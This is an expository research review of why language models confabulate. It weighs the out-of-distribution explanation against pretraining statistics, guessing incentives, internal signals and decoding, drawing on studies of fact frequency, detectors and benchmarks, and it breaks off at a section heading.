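# Testing the out-of-distribution explanation of confabulation in language models against rival explanations

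## What counts as fabrication, and what an explanation of it must predict

Large language models sometimes answer a factual question with an invented fact, such as a wrong date or the title of a dissertation that nobody wrote. These inventions read as smoothly as correct answers. AI researchers usually class them as "hallucination", though some prefer "confabulation", a term from clinical psychology. Researchers disagree about the cause. The out-of-distribution explanation is that a model invents an answer when the question lies outside the data it learned from. Others attribute the inventions to the statistics of learning from text, training that favours guessing, faulty internal signals of what the model has learned, or the procedure that picks each word.

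Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show the behaviour with a single question in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. Over three attempts the model returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. No one can work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in language, so a model that never learned the date can't either. It can reply that it does not know, or it can output a date, which will be right by luck about once in 365 tries and otherwise wrong.

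A wrong date in this situation is a fabrication, meaning a specific, plausible and false answer from a model that lacks the knowledge to answer. "I don't know" is an abstention, a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge. Refusals on safety grounds, such as declining to explain how to build a weapon, do not count as abstentions. The definition of fabrication specifies a specific answer because a model can also give a vaguer one. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true of Kalai, and it commits the model to much less than "30 September" does.

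### Hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" is the broader term, and its meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Their work led to the now standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text given to the model, and extrinsic ones, which that text cannot confirm. Many authors now use "extrinsic" for claims that contradict the training data or the outside world.

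Intrinsic errors can look very different from the birthday case. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is historically right but still an intrinsic hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. Neither error is a fabrication in the sense used here, because the prompt contains everything needed to answer correctly.

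A model can also get a fact wrong when tests show that it knows the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collects cases in which a model knows the correct answer but gives a wrong one to a particular prompt, with certainty above a set threshold. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to separate such errors from ignorance, with moderate success. Accuracy scores count both as wrong answers, but only ignorance leads to fabrication as defined above.

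Researchers seldom make these distinctions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

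"Confabulation" has a narrower history. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, credits the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients, and notes that in 1901 Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment" that fills a gap in memory. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a 61-year-old man with severe memory loss after heavy drinking, who took a test that includes questions to which "I don't know" is the normal reply. He answered that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. Such patients do not intend to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a man who said he had been married for 4 months when it had been 30 years and, when asked how he came to have four children, explained that they were adopted.

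Like patients who confabulate, language models fill gaps with plausible inventions, but the similarity does not go much further. Kopelman's patient drew on real memories from the wrong decade (he had been an aircraft technician 30 years earlier), whereas a model may never have learned the fact.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the statements in this text aren't labeled true or false. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning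 on example conversations and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. If the probability is spread thinly over many dates and the decoder samples from them, we would expect three attempts to give three different birthdays.

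A network computes many intermediate numbers, called internal activations, between its input and its output. Researchers can train a small classifier to detect a property from these activations, such as whether the answer will be right. They can also change the activations during a run to see whether the answer changes.

Calibration, one of two measures that recur in the experiments, is agreement between the probabilities that a model assigns and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts, which are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. If a model gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date the decoder draws will almost certainly be wrong.

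AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. For a model's confidence score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model that put 95% confidence on every right answer and 94% on every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration.

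### Counting the three outcomes

Accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, hides fabrication completely. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with these invented counts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 54 | 6 | 40% | 90% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 40% | 20% |

The last column comes from the formula

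fabrication rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained).

This measure is how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it does not get right. Model A gave false answers to 54 of 60 such questions, and Model B to 12 of 60.

Real models differ by nearly as much. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported 24% accuracy for its o4-mini and 22% for the later gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The formula above gives fabrication rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

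Graders have to decide how to score near misses. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 6,000 questions on 42 professional topics and told them to answer only if confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "25" is partially correct. Their hallucination rate is the same ratio with partial answers added to the denominator. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Models have improved a great deal since, but higher accuracy still does not mean a lower hallucination rate. On the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

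The rate also has weaknesses. A model that abstained on every question would score a perfect zero, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge. A model that abstains more often also withholds answers it would have got right. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, for almost the same net score. The most serious problem for anyone testing explanations is that "wrong" includes both fabrications and slips on facts the model has learned.

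### Lacking the answer, and answering anyway

A model fabricates only when it lacks the right answer and answers anyway. These two events may have separate causes. Explaining why a model never learned Kalai's birthday does not explain why it output "15 June" instead of "I don't know".

The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to distinguishing the two. They took questions that two mid-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had failed to answer correctly and reworded them, varying the instructions and decoding settings but adding no hints. If any version drew the correct answer, they treated the knowledge as present and called the error a "semantic illusion"; if every version drew a confident wrong answer, they called it a confabulation, which is close to fabrication as defined above. With ten variants per question, 62% of the failures were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.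 So on these tests most wrong answers were not fabrications. The split is rough, though, because one correct reply in many attempts is enough for the "illusion" label, and some of those replies may be lucky guesses. Adding more variants can only move questions out of the confabulation group.

Then they added an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the failures, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed. The instruction taught the models no facts, so it must have changed how they answered. The drop may overstate the decline in invented answers, because a question left the confabulation group as soon as a model admitted uncertainty on one variant, and the same model may have kept inventing answers to the others. Such an invitation also doesn't always help. The birthday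 question included one, and DeepSeek-V3 still produced three dates.

*The Character of Confabulation* reports a switch in the other direction in a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, tested on trivia questions. With step-by-step reasoning disabled, the model declined 69% of the time and was right 3% of the time. With reasoning enabled, it attempted every question, reached 17% accuracy and confabulated on 66%. The weights were the same in both conditions. However, the sample was only 200 replies, and reasoning evidently helped the model reach some answers, so the comparison is less clean than one that only adds an instruction.

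A model can lack an answer to different degrees. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes a model that does not know the answer at all, one that has it among a few candidates but favours none clearly, and one that knows it but still errs. Each calls for a different remedy. The first needs outside information or more training, the second could abstain, and an internal intervention might steer the third towards the answer.

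### The explanations and their tests

Two of the rival explanations mainly address why the model lacks the correct answer. According to the distribution-shift explanation, the question differs too much from the training data, in wording, subject or some other way, for what the model learned to carry over. The pretraining explanation requires no such difference. On this account, arbitrary facts that appear at most once in the training text cannot be inferred from patterns, so even a model that fits the text well will get some of them wrong.

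Other explanations concern why the model answers instead of abstaining. Fine-tuning on confident, specific answers may teach a model to fall back on the same kind of answer when a question is unfamiliar. Scoring rules that give nothing for "I don't know" may reward guessing. Or the model may have an internal signal that normally triggers abstention but sometimes fails, for instance when a familiar name suppresses it even though the model lacks the fact in question.

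Decoding can cause errors on either side of this division. Random sampling can select a wrong token even when the right one was more likely, and the model then continues from that token.

These mechanisms can all operate at once, so it is easy to explain any given error plausibly after the fact. An explanation is more credible if it identifies, before the model replies, which new questions will draw fabrications. That requires a property researchers can measure independently of the outcome, such as distance from the training data or how often a fact appears there. If the only evidence that a question was out of distribution is that the model got it wrong, the explanation has predicted nothing. The property must also separate fabrications from abstentions. The rarity of a birthday in the training data might predict very well whether a model knows it, but not whether the model will make up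 a date or say it doesn't know.

A hallucination detector that relies on estimates of uncertainty can look accurate largely because it flags replies in which the model has already said it is unsure, and those replies don't need a detector. Kim and colleagues ran seven such detectors. On average, the detectors gave their highest score, 0.61, to replies that openly expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions.

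The other test is to intervene on the suspected cause. If distribution shift causes fabrication, training on material closer to the question should reduce it. If the cause is an incentive to guess, changing the scoring rule should reduce it without adding new facts, and if the cause is a faulty internal signal, adjusting that signal directly should do the same. If the cause is random sampling, greedy decoding should help, though it cannot when the most likely answer is itself invented. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while methods that worked only on the model's existing output corrected almost none. This fits the idea that the model lacked the correct answers, but it doesn't explain why the model answered anyway. To settle that, researchers have to report correct, wrong and abstained replies separately,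 before and after the intervention, because making a model say "I don't know" to everything would also reduce fabrication to zero.

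## Distribution shift as the cause

A neural network produces an output for every input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on the training examples, and the network usually does well on similar inputs too. On inputs far from those examples, training has never compared the outputs with the right answers, so nothing ensures that they are true. A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so it always produces some token, and "I don't know" is only one of the many strings it could produce. Because the model learned from fluent text, its output will usually be fluent whether or not it is true.

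The strongest form of the out-of-distribution explanation is that distribution shift causes confabulation. Simpler networks also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that has learned only "cat" and "dog" has to call a giraffe one or the other. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, describe this sort of forced choice as the classifier's version of a hallucination. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, applies the idea to language models, which he says often hallucinate on queries that "exceed its knowledge or stray from the support of its training data". The "support" is the range of inputs that the data covers. Gumaan offers this as an intuition and runs no experiment. He also combines two separate claims, since a question can resemble the training data and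 still ask for a fact the model never learned.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* gives the idea a more general form. The 2025 paper criticises some earlier analyses for assuming a closed world, in which the training data adequately represents the conditions of use. In an open world, past experience doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases, so a model that generalises will sometimes generalise wrongly. The paper distinguishes this false generalisation from false memorisation, in which a model contradicts facts that were in its training data. Distribution shift could explain the first kind of error but does little to explain the second.

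### Four senses of "out of distribution"

With language models, "out of distribution" covers at least four situations.

The wording or the task can be unusual. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models for the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model, answered correctly that David Guetta is a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, is an actor. The model had learned the fact but could not retrieve it from the rarer name, so the error is a slip rather than a fabrication in the sense used here.

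A question can be ordinary even when its answer is missing from the pretraining text. A model may never have seen Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, but any large body of web text contains countless other birthdays. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard technical definition of distribution shift, in which the inputs come from a different distribution, P_OOD(x) ≠ P_train(x), while the rule linking inputs to correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same. By that definition, a question about one more stranger's birthday is hardly out of distribution. Kalai and colleagues derive errors on such facts without assuming any shift.

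Post-training can leave out situations that appear often in the pretraining text. Suppose every question in the fine-tuning examples comes with a confident answer that the model had already learned. Fine-tuning then never covers questions beyond the model's knowledge, even if the pretraining text is full of people saying they don't know.

Finally, the model's own output can lead it away from its training data. In pretraining, the model predicts each token after text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues text that it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd phrase in the output can leave the model continuing a passage unlike any it was trained on.

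The remedies differ too. Rewording the question might fix the Jack Back error, but it would not fix the birthday error, where the model would need another document or would have to abstain. So evidence that one kind of shift causes errors is only weak evidence that the other kinds do.

### Translation systems and classifiers

Some of the clearest evidence comes from machine translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English systems on medical text, then tested them on more medical text and on IT documents, law, the Koran and subtitles. Native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical text and 33–35% on the rest.

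The invented sentences often sound like the training data. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it". An instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which could have come from a medicine leaflet.

Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias was making the problem worse. They measured how much probability a system gave to correct translations and to random sentences of the same length from the medical test set. On unfamiliar source text, the system gave the correct translation clearly more probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave both about the same probability per word, so the later probabilities would have done little to correct a translation that had started badly. On medical text, the system gave the correct opening far more probability than a random one, so it seldom started badly.

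They then fine-tuned the systems with a method that scores whole translations the system generates, instead of training it to predict each word after a correct opening. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. Having to continue from their own words was therefore part of the problem, but most of the hallucinations remained. These results don't bear on abstention, because a translation system has no option to decline. It also has the source sentence, so it isn't missing a fact, unlike a model asked for a stranger's birthday.

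Kang and colleagues questioned the common belief that networks behave erratically on distant inputs. They found that predictions often drift towards a constant, which they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct output for example i, and L is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the proportion of each label in the training data. If a tenth of the training pictures show cars, a heavily distorted picture will tend to get a probability of about 10% for "car", whatever it shows.

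To measure distance, Kang and colleagues trained a separate small model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Its average score is 0.5 when the two sets look identical and 1 when it can separate them perfectly. As this score rose, predictions moved towards the constant across eight datasets, mostly of images but with one of text. In small image networks, the researchers also found that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool the network.

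In another of their experiments, a network could either assign a picture to one of ten classes or abstain. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the network learned to predict the reward for each choice. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best single choice to make for every picture. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more and more often. A standard classifier trained on the same pictures never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

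The two networks faced the same shift but behaved in opposite ways. Distance from the training data may explain why a network stops responding to the details of its input, but what it does then depends on how it was trained. Both networks chose from a short list of options, and fine-tuning may or may not give language models a similar fallback answer. A drift towards a constant also need not make invented answers sound hesitant, since a birthday drawn at random reads the same as one the model gives with high confidence.

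### Measuring distance from the training data

Researchers have used four main approaches to measure how far an input lies from a language model's training data.

One method is to count how often a fact appears in the training text. This requires an open corpus, such as the Pile or RedPajama, and usually a program that recognises when a phrase refers to a particular person or place. The program can then count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer.

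A cruder approach uses only strings of words. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from a question or answer appeared there. For a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, the sequences included "for the Communist". This method also works for questions with no obvious named subject, such as who said a famous line. However, a question made up entirely of common phrases can still ask for a fact that no document records.

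Perplexity uses the model's own probabilities as a stand-in for the corpus. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t after everything before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity can mean quite different things depending on the text. A high value for the question suggests unusual wording. A high value for the answer shows that the model was unsure which words to produce, which can happen with a perfectly ordinary question.

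The last approach is geometric. Researchers treat a model's internal activations for a text as a point in space. They collect the points for a reference set of texts, then measure how far a new point e lies from the average point μ. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)),

where Σ describes how the reference points spread out, so that a step in a direction where they vary little counts for more. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends reading such distances as signals of familiarity and not as measures of confidence in the answer. In that work the reference set is the training portion of each benchmark, so a distant point is unlike the benchmark's other examples. It may still be close to something in the pretraining data. A variant subtracts the distance to a broad general corpus, to separate novelty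 for the task from general rarity.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier scores based on geometric distance performed badly on generated text, and proposes computing the distance for each token and layer and feeding the results to a supervised method. This may make a better detector, but it is a weaker test of the out-of-distribution explanation. The supervised method learns from labelled answers which patterns of distance go with errors, so its success does not show that greater distance by itself means more errors.

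Zhang and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests, because they had access to both the RedPajama models and their training corpus. They tested the models on three question-answering benchmarks and labelled every answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination. On open questions, the frequency of the question's phrases in the corpus predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. On questions about a supplied passage, it had no measurable predictive value. The average log-probability of the answer, which carries the same information as its perplexity, was the best single predictor throughout.

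Combining the two helped a little. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, adding phrase counts raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1%. The gain was much larger on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. But the NQ-Open results varied widely between runs, and a single threshold on the log-probability already reached 64.2% there. Answers that were very common in the corpus were also often wrong, contrary to the expectation that familiar text is safe. This may well be because a model gives a stock answer when it lacks a fact.

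### Out-of-distribution detectors applied to hallucination

Computer vision has many methods for detecting images that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues adapted two of these methods to language models. They treat each step of text generation as a classification problem with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

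Before outputting a token, the model computes a vector z in its last layer. Each token v has a weight vector w_v and a constant b_v, and its score, called a logit, is w_v·z + b_v. The token with the highest logit, written ĉ, is the most likely next token.

The first detector, NCI, measures how well z lines up with the weight vector of the first choice:

NCI = cos(w_ĉ, z − μ) × ‖w_ĉ‖

Here, μ is the average of these vectors over the training data, and ‖w_ĉ‖ is the length of the weight vector. A high value means the model's state points strongly towards one token.

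The second detector, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token overtook the first choice. For a rival token c, this distance is approximately

|(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

The numerator of this distance is the gap between the two logits. The detector averages the distance over only the k strongest rivals, so that irrelevant tokens don't dilute the average, and divides the result by the length of z − μ. For both detectors, the researchers average the values over all tokens in a reply and flag the reply if the average falls below a threshold.

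Their main test used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and on two sets of mathematics problems. The AUROC values were:

| Score | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | AQuA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Maximum probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| fDBD, best choice of k | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |

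The detectors improve modestly on perplexity, and on CommonsenseQA the NCI score barely beats a simple baseline based on the model's highest token probabilities. The detectors also beat perplexity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where NCI scored 0.682 and perplexity scored 0.638.

These results don't show that hallucinated answers come from out-of-distribution inputs, because the scores don't measure distance from any data. The training data could have entered only through μ, but averaging the vectors for a whole pretraining corpus is impractical, so Liu and colleagues replaced μ with the point where the logits differ least from one another. In Llama-3.2-3B the constants b_v are all zero, which puts that point at the origin, so μ = 0. The NCI formula then simplifies to w_ĉ·z / ‖z‖, the top logit divided by the length of the vector, and fDBD becomes a scaled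 average of the gaps between the top logit and the others. Both measure how decisively the model favors its first choice, which is uncertainty at the output. When the researchers instead set μ to an average from CommonsenseQA training questions, the AUROC of NCI dropped to 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity.

The tests also provide little evidence about fabrication. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect response as a hallucination, including arithmetic slips and bad choices from a list. They report that their detectors' advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Those short factual questions are the most similar to the birthday case.

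### How often a fact appears

The best support for the out-of-distribution explanation in language models comes from counting how often facts appear in training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched several training corpora for documents relevant to trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, correctly answered 25% of questions with 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

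Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. When people answered with the background text in front of them, they did best on questions with few relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. Because this experiment intervenes on the suspected cause, it is stronger evidence than a correlation.

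To predict accuracy, the count must cover documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted accuracy. A model may, for example, have been trained on many documents about a person, none of which gave that person's birthday.

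Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as an easily obtained substitute for counts of how often a subject appears in training data. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model of the time and about 0.1 for a much smaller model. Popularity mattered little for some kinds of question. Models often got a person's country right, apparently from clues in the name rather than learned facts about the person, and they tended to answer "red" when asked for a colour. So a correct answer doesn't always show that the model learned the fact.

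Later work with open corpora has supported the link between a fact's frequency and its recall, but has also found that other factors matter. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through six stages of training and found a strong linear relationship, across languages, between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it. The relationship appeared early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. It also found that a one-billion-parameter model was more accurate on facts whose subject and answer appeared together under their explicit names.

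Nishida and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a rare fact from that of a rare name. They took about 14,700 facts, used Wikipedia's redirect pages to find other names for each subject, and tested 13 models. Changes in spelling or punctuation made little difference, but aliases and abbreviations, especially initials, often turned a right answer into a wrong one. Sometimes a different name corrected a wrong answer. Pythia-12B, for example, named the right sport for a footballer when given his nickname, Pepillo II, but the wrong one when given his full name.

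For the models with open training data, the researchers also counted how often each name appeared and how often each subject appeared under any name. Both counts predicted accuracy, but only weakly once the researchers held the other constant. Across all names, the partial correlations were 0.06 to 0.15 for the subject's total frequency and 0.04 to 0.10 for the frequency of the particular name, so even the largest accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Unusual wording and a thinly documented subject therefore seem to contribute separately to errors, but neither is much help in predicting whether a model will answer an individual question correctly.

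These studies don't fully support the claim that rarity causes fabrication, because they leave out the facts most clearly absent from training. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because a zero usually meant that the counting program had failed. Nishida and colleagues also discarded zero counts, partly for the same reason.

The other gap is in the outcome measured. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues for the finding that models are more likely to fabricate information about rarer concepts, but those studies measured accuracy. A model that said "I don't know" to every rare question would have shown the same drop in accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues gave the models four sample questions with answers and had them complete a fifth. Nearly every failure is likely to be a wrong answer, because nothing in that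 prompt suggests abstaining.

The link between rarity and error can disappear when researchers measure invented answers directly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.2, on matching medical terms to codes in a standard catalogue. The models invented codes only very slightly more often for rarer concepts. How often a term's exact wording appeared had effectively no correlation with invention (−0.006), so misspellings and one-off abbreviations were no riskier than common phrases. However, the frequencies came from the test dataset and may differ a lot from those in the pretraining data.

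### Errors from familiar patterns

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* that familiarity can itself cause errors. If distance from the training data causes false answers, models should instead be reliable on familiar material. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. Text about short distances usually favours walking, and that association seems to outweigh the fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

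Their theory describes a prompt as activating competing associations. Each pairs a cue, such as "50 metres", with a task, such as choosing how to travel. Write π for how often such a pair occurs in pretraining. If the wrong path is at least as confident in its answer as the right path is, then approximately

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ π(wrong pair) / π(right pair).

A misleading pair that is ten times as common would make the wrong answer at least about ten times as likely. This result rests on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two paths. The researchers acknowledge that a model that has often seen both cues together can learn which one matters and may then avoid the error.

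The test of this idea used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both and then adds a fact that rules one out. A description might fit both Einstein and Fermi, but add that the person "did not formulate" special relativity. Given only the two names, models from four companies chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of questions, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

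The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, and in 61% of those cases it answered both separate questions correctly. Across all the models, both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. So in most of these errors, the model could produce at least some of the relevant knowledge when asked for it alone. Where the model knew the facts, the error was a slip. Hu and colleagues state that their study does not cover invention from missing knowledge or failures to abstain.

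The evidence that frequent patterns caused the errors is indirect, because the models' training data is secret and nobody could count the competing associations. The researchers did check whether models simply prefer famous names, using Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and found that they don't. In every setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, for example, erred on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. Questions with at least one very famous scientist were also easier, which fits the older finding that models do better on well-documented subjects. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are drawn to the wrong name by particular associations, such as a scientist's link to an award or a university. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly argues that rarity affects which facts a model stores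 but doesn't explain why a model that has the facts picks the wrong name. It looks to the relative strength of competing associations to explain that.

### The circularity objection

Almost every new question, described in enough detail, is a combination that never appeared in training, including the questions that models answer correctly. So it is circular to call a question out of distribution only because the model got it wrong. This objection applies to someone who favours the out-of-distribution explanation and could reply that the Einstein question is out of distribution because descriptions of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity are rare, even though text about the theory is common.

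*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) concedes that true out-of-distribution data is difficult to define for models trained on very large amounts of text, and starts with a toy model instead. The toy model is trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, so adding typos to a chosen share of the words produces a shift of known size. The out-of-distribution label is loose enough that the paper also applies it to differences in style and to prompts designed to defeat safety training.

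Still, the objection applies only when researchers label inputs out-of-distribution after seeing the model's answers. Wang and Sennrich chose their text domains before they judged any translations. Kang and colleagues computed distance with a separate model that had no information about whether the predictions were right, and document counts don't depend on a model's answers either. The out-of-distribution explanation could therefore have failed any of these tests.

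Fixing the definition in advance also makes it possible to find counterexamples. *OODBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using images selected as out of distribution. About 35% of the images led to hallucinations, so shift was not sufficient to cause an error in that test. The paper adds that hallucinations can also occur without shift. Measuring how much shift contributed would require comparing the 35% with the error rate on familiar images.

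For fabrication, the most revealing comparison is between obscure subjects and invented ones. No document describes a painter whom a researcher has just made up, so if fabrication keeps increasing with distance from the training data, models should fabricate most about invented subjects. *HalluHard* (2026) tested this with short questions in five fields. In the arts and in research, models struggled with real but little-known subjects, yet were more likely to abstain when the subject was made up. It suggests that little-known subjects leave some traces in the training data, while invented ones usually leave no consistent trace. *PhantomBench* instead found that models treated nonexistent concepts much as they treated rare ones, which would fit a fabrication rate that rises with rarity and then levels off. The *HalluHard* result is harder to reconcile with distance as the cause, because the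 models were more cautious about subjects that were entirely absent from their training data than about subjects they had seen a little of.

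## Errors that pretraining produces without any shift

A language model can state falsehoods even if its training text is free of errors and every question resembles that text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) set aside out-of-distribution prompts, such as one beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", and considered an ideal, unchanging world. They proved that a model fitted well to text from such a world will still produce falsehoods at some minimum rate. A 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and abstentions, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

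Pretraining produces errors because predicting text is a different task from stating facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a model that writes whole sentences like this one by itself will mostly describe lunches that never happened. Kalai and Vempala call facts about who ate what arbitrary, because no rule determines them. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and they see no statistical reason for errors on those.

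### From generating answers to classifying them

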